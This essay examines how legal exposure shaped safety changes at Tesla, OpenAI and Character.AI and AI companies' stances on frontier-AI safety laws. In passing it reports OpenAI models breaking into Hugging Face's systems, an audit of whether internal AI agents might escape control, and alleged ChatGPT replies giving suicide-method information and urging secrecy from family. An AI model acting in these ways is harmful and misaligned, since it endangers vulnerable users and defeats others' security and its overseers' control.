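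In December 2025 the California DMV adopted an administrative judge's proposed decision that Tesla's terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, according to the department's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It gave Tesla 60 days to fix the problem or face a suspension of its licences. Tesla had already added wording to "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise it. The company then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

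Tesla kept the name of its driver-assistance system until it faced a 30-day ban on sales in its largest American market. Changing the name would have cost little, so expense can't explain the delay. Tesla may have been reluctant to admit hazards, since a humbler name would have made it clear to buyers that the car needed constant watching. No internal document confirms this motive, however, and a well-known brand name is valuable even when it isn't used to hide a hazard.

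Tesla also warned drivers about the system repeatedly. The ten-page section on driver assistance in its 2016 manual contained 16 warnings, and alerts in the car reminded drivers to hold the wheel. A company that wanted to conceal the danger altogether wouldn't have done this. But most people hear the system's name and see the advertising before they buy the car, and read the manual afterward, if at all. Warnings in the manual therefore lose Tesla few sales, and they help it in court.

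### The Benavides verdict

The largest test of these arguments arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

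Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator to exceed Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road. The car had displayed a warning that it wouldn't brake. McGee testified that he knew he was responsible for driving, which weakens the claim that the name "Autopilot" had misled him. Still, the road was not the kind for which Tesla's manual recommended Autosteer. If Autosteer had been unavailable there, McGee would have had to steer for himself and might have left the phone on the floor.

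In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The total is about $243 million, or $120 for every car in the 2023 recall. Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026). The company objected that the jury shouldn't have heard Musk's public claims about Autopilot, which had helped to sell the cars, but Judge Beth Bloom rejected this and upheld the verdict in February 2026.

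Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in the summer of 2026. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) emphasizes that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) urged the court not to create a duty to adopt safety features that aren't industry standard, much as Ryobi had argued that the Osorio verdict amounted to a ruling against every cheap saw.

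It is unclear whether the jury heard about Tesla's later software changes. Rule 407 would normally bar using the 2023 recall to prove a defect, but it would not bar the 2016 update, which came before the crash.

### When a fix can reach every car

Most redesigns leave the old units unchanged, and in the earlier worked example, 100 future claims from those units added $5 million to the firm's losses.

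Suppose the firm could instead send the fix to every old unit and prevent half of those injuries. Without the fix, it would pay an average of $30 million on 100 claims, each for $1 million and with a 30% chance of success. With it, only 50 people get hurt, and their chance of winning stays at 30% because their units already had the improvement. The fix therefore saves the firm $15 million on average, instead of costing it $5 million. This means remote updates remove much of the reason to fear a redesign. They don't help with injuries that have already happened, and they make delay harder to defend, because anyone hurt the week before an update can ask why the company didn't send it sooner.

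An update also lets a company fix a problem without declaring a safety defect. In September 2021, a month after NHTSA began investigating crashes into emergency vehicles, Tesla sent out software that helped its cars detect emergency lights in the dark, but it didn't file a recall. In a letter the next month, NHTSA (2021) asked about the update and reminded Tesla that a carmaker must file a recall when it finds a safety defect. A recall notice describes the defect, and a plaintiff may later quote that description, so a company that fears admissions has a reason to prefer a quiet update. A company that improves its software every few weeks may also not think of each change as a recall. NHTSA raised the issue again in 2024, asking why Tesla had left two updates out of the Autopilot recall, including one meant to reduce skidding crashes.

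Software fixes are also easier to undo than hardware fixes. After the recall, Tesla changed the sensitivity of the new checks that run after a driver turns on Autopilot, and NHTSA had to ask what the change did. A company can weaken a safeguard in two million cars as quickly as it can strengthen one, and owners may not notice.

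## Protections in consumer chatbots

A company that runs a chatbot only has to change its own computers, whereas Tesla had to send new software to two million cars. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, both made changes after families sued them over the deaths of teenagers. The first changes came within weeks of the lawsuits, and Character.AI's came the same day. A company that feared admitting fault above all would not have acted so quickly. But other measures took longer, and OpenAI never released a hidden mark for ChatGPT's text, apparently because it expected to lose users.

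### Hosted services and sold products

A chatbot is a hosted service, meaning it runs on the company's computers and customers reach it over the internet. When the company replaces the software, everyone gets the new version, and the old one can't hurt anybody else. Liability for the old version is then limited to injuries that have already happened.

Delaying a safeguard can cost a chatbot company more than the liability it avoids. Suppose the company faces 20 claims of $10 million each, and a new safeguard, treated as an admission, would raise each claimant's chance of winning by five percentage points. That would add $10 million to its expected liability for past injuries. Without the safeguard, two more users are hurt each month, and each has a $10 million claim with a 30% chance of success, so each month's delay adds $6 million. After two months, waiting has cost more than the admission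 would have. A carmaker would gain less by hurrying, because most of next month's injuries would come from cars it had already sold.

A company can also choose to keep an old version running. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew the older GPT-4o, then brought it back for paying users who missed it. It then kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 2026. A company that lets people download a model can no longer decide when an old version stops running, so its position is closer to a carmaker's.

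Hosted services also preserve better evidence. Investigators have to reconstruct a car crash, but a chatbot company usually has the conversation word for word, with the time of each message. Replacing the model doesn't erase those records. An expert witness might give the stored messages to the new version to see whether it would have answered differently.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege in their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, urged him to hide his intentions from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, and no court has decided the matter.

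| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue; OpenAI describes weaknesses in its safeguards |
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI promises parental controls within a month |
| 29 September 2025 | Parental controls launch |
| 14 October 2025 | OpenAI says it will relax some restrictions |
| November 2025 | Seven more lawsuits arrive; OpenAI answers the Raines |
| January 2026 | ChatGPT begins estimating users' ages |
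| February 2026 | OpenAI announces alerts to a contact chosen by an adult user |
| July 2026 | OpenAI widens the alerts it sends to parents |

The first response shows how a safety announcement can become evidence. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that it had planned to share more after its next big update, but that recent cases had persuaded it to do so sooner. It explained that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. The Raines' lawyers quoted this in the amended complaint as an "admission" that OpenAI had known of the flaw and kept selling the product.

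The lawyers made similar use of an improved safety test. OpenAI had apparently tested GPT-4o with single questions, and the model scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions. For GPT-5, the company switched to longer conversations, in which GPT-4o scored only 73.5%. The Raines argue that the old test concealed the danger. Castaing's imaginary engineer had the same problem when better brakes became evidence against the old ones.

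OpenAI went ahead with its changes anyway. It said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that the work was already under way, and set out plans for the next 120 days. An earlier start is plausible, since five weeks is a short time to build parental controls from nothing, but no public document shows when the work began. The lawsuit may only have brought the launch forward.

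### Character.AI's restrictions on minors

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had spent months talking to one of its characters. The same day, the company announced a pop-up directing users to a suicide hotline, a reminder after an hour of use and changes to what minors would see. In December 2024, days after families in Texas also sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers. It introduced weekly activity reports for parents in March 2025.

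The judge in Garcia's case allowed most of the claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). She ruled early in the case, before any trial.

In October 2025 Character.AI went much further, announcing that from 25 November users under 18 could no longer hold open-ended conversations with its characters and that it would introduce age checks. It cited news reports and questions from regulators. Its chief executive said that minors made up less than 10% of users, so the company lost some business but kept most of it.

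A ban on minors looks more like an admission of fault than a pop-up does, because it suggests that the service was never suitable for them. Character.AI adopted its ban while Garcia's case was awaiting trial. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states on undisclosed terms. Because of the settlement, no court had to decide whether Garcia's jury could hear about the ban.

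### Whether the lawsuits delayed the fixes

Both companies changed their products before the cases were over, which suggests that fear of seeming to admit fault wasn't their main motive. OpenAI did so with little legal protection. The Raines sued in a California state court, and since the *Ault* decision on gear boxes, California's rule against using later repairs as evidence hasn't applied to strict liability claims. The family's claims include strict liability, so if the court treats ChatGPT as a product, a jury may well hear about the parental controls.

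We can't tell from the lawsuits what the companies feared before anyone sued. An early safeguard might have drawn attention to a danger that few people knew about. By October 2025, doing nothing carried its own legal and political risks. Newspapers around the world were reporting Adam Raine's death by late August. In September the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from OpenAI, Character.AI and five other companies about chatbots and children. In October California passed a law requiring companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

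The companies could also choose which fixes to make. The Raines call the parental controls "cosmetic" and say that OpenAI refused the change that mattered, a return to its old rule on conversations about self-harm. Restoring a rule would be a clearer admission of fault than adding a feature, because it would imply that dropping the rule was a mistake. OpenAI could therefore have refused this change for fear of admitting fault, even though that fear didn't prevent the other changes. But it may have had other reasons to keep the newer rule.

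### Ending or redirecting conversations about suicide

In its 2022 guidelines, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". The company replaced these guidelines in May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o. It now instructed the model to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give them crisis resources, but added that the model "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI changed "should not" to "should never" and moved self-harm from its list of banned content to a section about taking extra care.

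Cost can't explain the rule change. A refusal costs almost nothing to run, since a stock sentence takes less computing than a long reply. OpenAI already had software that rated messages for signs of self-harm, and the Raines say it flagged 377 of Adam's. ChatGPT also refused requests for copyrighted song lyrics.

The Raines allege that OpenAI made the new rule because it wanted longer conversations. They point to the timing and to Adam's use, which they say rose from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025. Both fit their explanation, but they quote no internal document in which anyone gives engagement as the reason for the rule.

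The wording of the rule, which required the model to listen and suggest help, suggests another motive. A flat refusal may leave a suicidal person feeling rejected. The old guideline was also narrower than the family claims. It covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which doesn't obviously include a teenager saying that he feels hopeless.

OpenAI had options between a flat refusal and an endless conversation. In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT immediately tell suicidal users that it isn't human, and direct them to someone they trust or to a crisis line. A model can also keep talking while withholding information about suicide methods. OpenAI's rules already prohibited the model from enabling self-harm, so part of the alleged failure was that the model broke those rules, and restoring their old wording might not have fixed that.

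OpenAI was similarly reluctant to cut off long sessions. By September 2025 it was reminding users to take breaks but still did not end their conversations, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI to route sensitive conversations to GPT-5, introduce parental controls*.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a reason for loosening restrictions in a post on 14 October 2025, which the Raines reproduce. He wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to protect people with mental health problems, and that this had made it "less useful/enjoyable" for many others. Now that it had new tools, the company would relax the limits and "treat adult users like adults". He denied that the aim was to increase use. OpenAI announced this seven weeks after being sued, which suggests that its position in court was not its main concern. The post is evidence that convenience and respect for adults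 were motives, but engagement may also have been one, because people generally spend more time with a product they enjoy.

Later safeguards may have annoyed users less. OpenAI reported that giving its GPT-5.5 Instant model short summaries of earlier warning signs improved its safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. These are the company's own tests, but they suggest that once it had developed the technique, it could have made ChatGPT safer without annoying most people.

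### Parental controls and false alarms

Instagram introduced supervision tools for parents in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI launched parental controls for all ChatGPT users on 29 September 2025, according to its *Introducing parental controls* (2025). It hasn't published their cost. The software should be cheap for a company of its size, but OpenAI also has people review possible emergencies before alerting a parent, and that expense grows with the number of users.

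Parents can link their account to a teenager's, which adds content filters and lets them set limits. Parents can't read the conversations, and the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, though the parent is notified, according to Thurrott. At launch, OpenAI alerted parents only when it detected "acute distress", but it later widened the alerts. The Raines object that the controls are optional and that a Washington Post reporter bypassed them in minutes. They also say the system doesn't alert parents when a child discusses suicide. That claim is too strong, because a discussion that shows acute distress should trigger an alert.

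These limits protect teenagers' privacy, which may matter most to those who have reason to fear their parents. They also limit false alarms. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Suppose that share holds for a million teenagers, and that software catches 90% of those at risk while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest:

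- 1,500 teenagers are at risk, and the software flags 1,350 of them.
- 998,500 are not, and the software flags 9,985 of them.

About seven of every eight alerts would be wrong. Human reviewers can remove many of these false alerts, but the company has to pay them and let them read private messages. Missed cases are also a problem. The Raines say that OpenAI's software gave a 0% risk score to the last photograph Adam sent, which showed his preparations.

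False alarms are a good reason to be careful about contacting parents or locking an account, but not to withhold a hotline number, because a user who doesn't need it can ignore it.

### Age checks

ChatGPT's terms required users to be at least 13, and those under 18 to have a parent's permission, but OpenAI did little to check during ChatGPT's first three years. Tools for checking age existed by 2022, when Instagram began testing a service that estimates it from a video selfie. In October 2025, OpenAI was still building a system to predict from users' behaviour whether they were under 18 (OpenAI, 2025). It began using the system in ChatGPT in January 2026. Adults wrongly classified as minors can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

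Predicting age from data that the company already holds should cost little per user. Checking documents costs more and usually involves an outside firm. OpenAI emphasized privacy more than cost. In September 2025 Altman wrote that asking adults for identification compromised their privacy but was worth it to protect teenagers. He also described safety, freedom and privacy as principles that conflict. Concern for privacy explains why OpenAI preferred prediction to checking everyone's documents, but it explains less well why OpenAI had neither for three years. Age checks also drive some users away, so a wish for growth would explain the delay too.

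### How OpenAI defends the lawsuits

OpenAI answered the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes OpenAI as also blaming his "misuse" of the product. Gizmodo reported that he had no parental permission and that the terms prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards.

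Ryobi similarly blamed the user for not fitting his saw's blade guard. But if OpenAI makes this argument by citing a rule about parental permission, the family can ask why the company didn't enforce the rule, and the later age checks would help to show that it could have.

In another case, over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That case is in federal court, where Rule 407 limits the use of later safeguards as evidence, even in claims about defective products. The same update to ChatGPT could therefore be admissible against OpenAI in San Francisco but not in Florida.

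No court appears to have ruled on whether a jury can hear about safeguards added to a chatbot later. Such a ruling is most likely to come in the California cases, which a court has combined for their early stages. Fortune (2025) counted seven new lawsuits in November 2025, and more have followed. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI told readers to expect further cases and announced the alerts to an adult's chosen contact.

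In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says it will keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". The dates of its updates support this, though a defendant has every reason to say it. The company has been more guarded about old conversations, filing Adam's under seal and citing their sensitivity. His family then chose to keep only part of them secret.

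### The states' claims about safety advertising

State governments have mostly challenged what OpenAI said about ChatGPT. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the main allegation is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents, while its products did harm. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent, that its guardrails are easy to get round, and that it made its models flattering and humanlike to keep people using them. Some of the complaints cite OpenAI's reports of AI agents breaking into outside systems.

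Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October, alleging that ChatGPT "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability" and promotes self-harm (Bot Mutiny, *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT*, 2026). The state also relies on a law protecting children online, but most of that law concerns services where users interact with one another, so it may not cover private chats with a machine. Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, was funding the attorney general's campaign for the U.S. Senate (Klibanoff, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, 2026). That is a reason to examine the accusations closely, though it doesn't make them false. No court has ruled on the state's claims.

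Texas is seeking a ban on ChatGPT for minors, independent safety reviews and up to $10,000 per violation, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims, Seeks ChatGPT Ban* (2026). If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 users, the penalty could reach $1 billion. The reviews would give outsiders a say in OpenAI's designs.

A company that advertises an imperfect safeguard can be sued for exaggerating what it does. This risk is separate from the fear that adding a safeguard will look like an admission. OpenAI already faces such a lawsuit over its parental controls. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, begins by disputing a statement about them on the company's web page, with the words "Not so." Reynolds avoided this problem with its Premier cigarette by forbidding sales staff to call it safe.

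The risk should make a company more careful about advertising a safeguard, but it is a weaker reason not to build one. It doesn't seem to have deterred OpenAI from doing either. Six weeks after Florida sued, OpenAI announced that it would also alert parents when it banned their teenager's account for violent activity.

### The unreleased text watermark

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets software recognise writing by a particular AI model. It could help a teacher spot an essay copied from a chatbot or a website filter out fake reviews. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, described a method in November 2022 and said a colleague had built a working prototype.

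A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability, then picking one at random. Aaronson's method replaces the random pick:

1. A secret key and the last few words together produce a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each possible next word.
2. The software chooses the word with the highest value of *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is that word's probability.
3. A detector with the same key recalculates the numbers for a finished text. In human writing they average about 0.5, and in watermarked writing they are higher.

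Suppose "large" has a probability of 0.6 and "big" has 0.4, and the key assigns them 0.5 and 0.7. Combining these numbers gives scores of about 0.32 for "large" and 0.41 for "big", so the software writes "big", the word with the higher score. Across many different sentences, "large" is still chosen 60% of the time, so readers notice nothing. One word is weak evidence, but a few hundred give a clear signal, and the method adds very little computing.

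In August 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing internal documents and people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had debated for about two years whether to release a watermark for ChatGPT's text. The tool had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective on long enough passages. Tests had found that it didn't make ChatGPT's writing worse, and staff involved in the tests concluded that the company therefore had a weak case for withholding it.

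OpenAI had also commissioned two surveys in April 2023. People worldwide supported a tool for detecting AI writing by four to one. But nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if OpenAI added a watermark and a rival didn't, and 69% thought detection would lead to false accusations.

This is better evidence of motive than exists for the other measures because it dates from when OpenAI was still deciding, although it comes through a newspaper. It suggests that OpenAI feared losing sales, as Johns-Manville did, but for a different reason. A watermark would make ChatGPT less useful to anyone who wanted to pass off its writing as their own, without implying that the product was dangerous. The people who would benefit, such as teachers, mostly aren't the ones choosing a chatbot. People tend to overstate in surveys what they will give up, so the real loss might have been much smaller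 than 30%.

OpenAI publicly gave two other reasons. It said that the watermark survived light paraphrasing, but that someone could remove it by translating the text or having another model reword it. It also worried that the tool would stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. The first objection is true, but a watermark would still catch people who didn't try to remove it. The second is a legitimate concern, since a teacher may not distinguish a student who had AI correct their grammar from one who had it write everything. In 2023 OpenAI had already withdrawn an earlier detector, which didn't use a watermark, after finding that it wrongly flagged 9% of human writing.

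In October 2024 Google reported that it had watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot. Users rated watermarked and unmarked text about equally across nearly 20 million responses. Google's use of watermarking weakened the objection that no rival would adopt it, though people who wanted unmarked text could still get it elsewhere.

A rule for every company would remove most of that worry. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect, as far as technically feasible. It exempts tools that only help with ordinary editing. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, although the European Commission had proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027. California's AI Transparency Act, also due to take effect on 2 August 2026, covers images, video and audio but not text.

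## Mandatory safety rules for frontier AI developers

When a law requires every AI company to mark the text its models generate, none of them loses users to a rival by obeying. The same should hold for safety laws that cover all frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Yet several of these companies have opposed such laws, including cheap ones. Their objections have depended more on how much power a law would take from them than on how much compliance would cost. They readily promise to publish safety plans, but they are warier of letting someone else decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Power and cost are hard to separate, though, because a company that can't release its model also loses a great deal of money.

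### What the rules cost and who decides

Bills on frontier AI mostly combine four measures:

| Measure | Direct cost | What the company no longer decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety plan | Very low | Whether to publish a plan and keep to it |
| Reporting incidents | Low, apart from monitoring | Whom to tell, and when |
| Paying outside evaluators | Probably a few million dollars a year | Whether its safety case is convincing |
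| Letting the government block a release | Nothing until used, then possibly billions | Whether the model goes on sale |

Requiring a safety plan costs these companies little because they already write one. When Anthropic endorsed a California bill that required such plans, it said the bill would formalise what it and many rivals were doing anyway.

Evaluators cost more, but not much by the standards of the industry. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but if each evaluator had cost $500,000 a year, the bill would have been about $265,000. A review of every serious risk would cost more, but even at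 ten times the price, three reviews a year would come to about $8 million. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion.

Giving the government power to block a model can cost its developer far more than paying for evaluators. Suppose a new model earns $1 billion a month and its developer sees a 2% chance that the government will wrongly block it for three months. The expected loss is 0.02 × 3 × $1 billion, or $60 million, more than seven times the evaluators' bill. A company that cared only about money would therefore also resist the blocking power most. To tell whether a company has other motives, we have to look at which details of a bill it objects to.

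### California's first attempt

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, report incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down.

The companies had already accepted part of this. At a summit in Seoul that May, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill anyway. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that a state law could drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that Kwon hadn't criticised a single provision of the bill. Musk said that California should probably pass it.

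In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked legislators to drop a planned state agency from the bill and to limit the state's power to act before any harm occurred. It proposed instead making companies liable if a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe. That would have let each company design its own safeguards but increased what the company might owe if they failed. A company that mainly feared lawsuits would be unlikely to propose this, so Anthropic seems to have cared more about controlling its own safeguards. After the legislature amended the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

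### OpenAI's change of position

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents to the state, but it doesn't require them to hire auditors. OpenAI opposed this law too, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI's objections again concerned who would regulate it. It was willing to do the paperwork once, but not separately for each state. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025, when state legislatures had 741 AI bills pending, OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws and offer companies a voluntary framework instead. That August, it suggested to Newsom that California treat companies as compliant if they had joined a federal testing agreement or signed the European Union's code of practice for AI.

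In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to sign all of the European code, which contains similar duties. Google signed too, but warned that some requirements might expose trade secrets. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law it was meant to explain. Meta could afford compliance at least as easily as Anthropic, so expense is a poor explanation for its refusal.

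During 2026 OpenAI moved a long way:

| Date | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Opposes SB 1047 |
| March 2025 | Asks for voluntary federal rules that override state laws |
| 2025 | Opposes SB 53 |
| By mid-July 2026 | Endorses Illinois's approach, which includes compulsory outside audits |
| August 2026 | Asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
| September 2026 | Calls for mandatory national rules and backs four more California bills |

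OpenAI's August request would extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to watch for and report conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Two of OpenAI's own models had done this in July, when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The request is weak evidence that OpenAI was unworried about making admissions, because it had already announced the break-in and the new duty would have revealed nothing more about it. The duty would also have bound rivals who had said less.

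In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), attributed the September change to a recent jump in what AI models can do. He acknowledged that OpenAI hadn't previously endorsed some of the four California bills. But he listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported" without mentioning that the company had earlier opposed it.

The Hugging Face break-in can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI endorsed the Illinois approach before it announced the incident. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that often criticises the company, told Politico he was pleasantly surprised. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) offers another explanation, which is that with Congress deadlocked, Lehane was trying to get one state after another to adopt similar laws. He called this "reverse federalism". Lehane's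 *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as steps toward a common baseline. Politico noted that these laws were generally more permissive than safety advocates wanted and would give OpenAI a stable legal framework.

On this account, fear of precedent gave OpenAI a reason to oppose state laws at first and to support mild ones later. California's law did set a precedent. New York followed with its own transparency law, and Illinois then added audits. A company that expects to be regulated anyway may do better to help write a moderate law than to hold out and get a strict one. The saw makers did something similar when they developed a new blade guard while resisting a federal rule.

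The record of state bills is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute, compared state bills up to June 2026. The strictest had failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law. Lobbying could explain this, or legislators may have found the modest bills easier to defend.

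OpenAI's preference for national rules has been more consistent, which suggests that it is sincere. The company argued for federal regulation in 2024, when it wanted to stop a state bill, and again in 2026, when it was supporting several state bills. Its position on whether the rules should be binding did change. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026, a day after the White House issued an executive order on AI and in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. By then OpenAI had good reason to expect a federal law and to want to influence it.

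Rules can also help large companies by burdening small ones, but little in Lehane's proposal suggests this. He wants the rules to cover only a handful of well-funded laboratories and to exempt start-ups. He also argues against using safety law to restrict open models, which anyone can download and which compete with OpenAI's on price.

Lehane's September post is least definite about the power to stop a company. He wants governments to set shared safety standards for when development should slow or stop. He promises that OpenAI, under its own policy, will stop work it can't make safe, but he doesn't say who could order it to stop.

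### Outside evaluators

A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require big developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with the other two companies over the proposal. All three would have paid similar fees, so cost doesn't explain why they took different sides. They may have disagreed more about the terms than about the principle of independent audits, since Lehane's September post lists such audits in Massachusetts among the measures OpenAI supports.

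He added that OpenAI would rather have the federal government require these assessments, so that the same standards govern evaluators' qualifications, their security and their access to sensitive information. This is partly a reasonable worry about trade secrets, because an evaluator has to see how a model works to judge whether it is dangerous, and leaked details could be worth billions to a competitor.

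Developers have accepted evaluators when they could set the terms. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI, took part in a voluntary pilot that examined whether AI agents used inside the companies might escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

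A voluntary audit takes little control away from the developer. The company decides whether to take part, may be able to remove confidential material, and has no legal duty to act on the result. A compulsory audit could take away much more control, but only if someone other than the developer sets the standards and a bad result has consequences. Two laws could therefore cost a developer the same but leave it with very different amounts of control.

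### The power to block a release

In September 2026 Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could also block the release of models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises these terms from a Reuters report based mainly on unnamed Senate aides. The senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

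A month later Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. The draft would require the Commerce Department to convince a federal court before it could block anything. The order matters. Suppose a court takes 30 days to rule on a model that earns $1 billion a month. If the government can block the model first, the developer loses $1 billion even if it wins the case. If the government has to go to court first, the developer loses nothing in the meantime, but a dangerous model stays in use for 30 days unless the court issues an emergency order.

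Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the draft bill's other terms. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model. The draft would pre-empt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave laws on child safety and civil rights alone. Evaluators would register with the department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the result.

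Anthropic had sounded bolder in June, when it proposed letting governments block dangerous deployments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. It also wanted state rules to stay in force unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as its own proposal, Quartz (2026) reported.

### The case against Anthropic's draft

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Obernolte, a Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a bill that overrode state AI laws. According to LawAI, a research group that studies AI law, Trahan said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had helped persuade her.

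In Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim argues that the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act in several ways:

- Evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.
- The court would give no deference to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft didn't tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.
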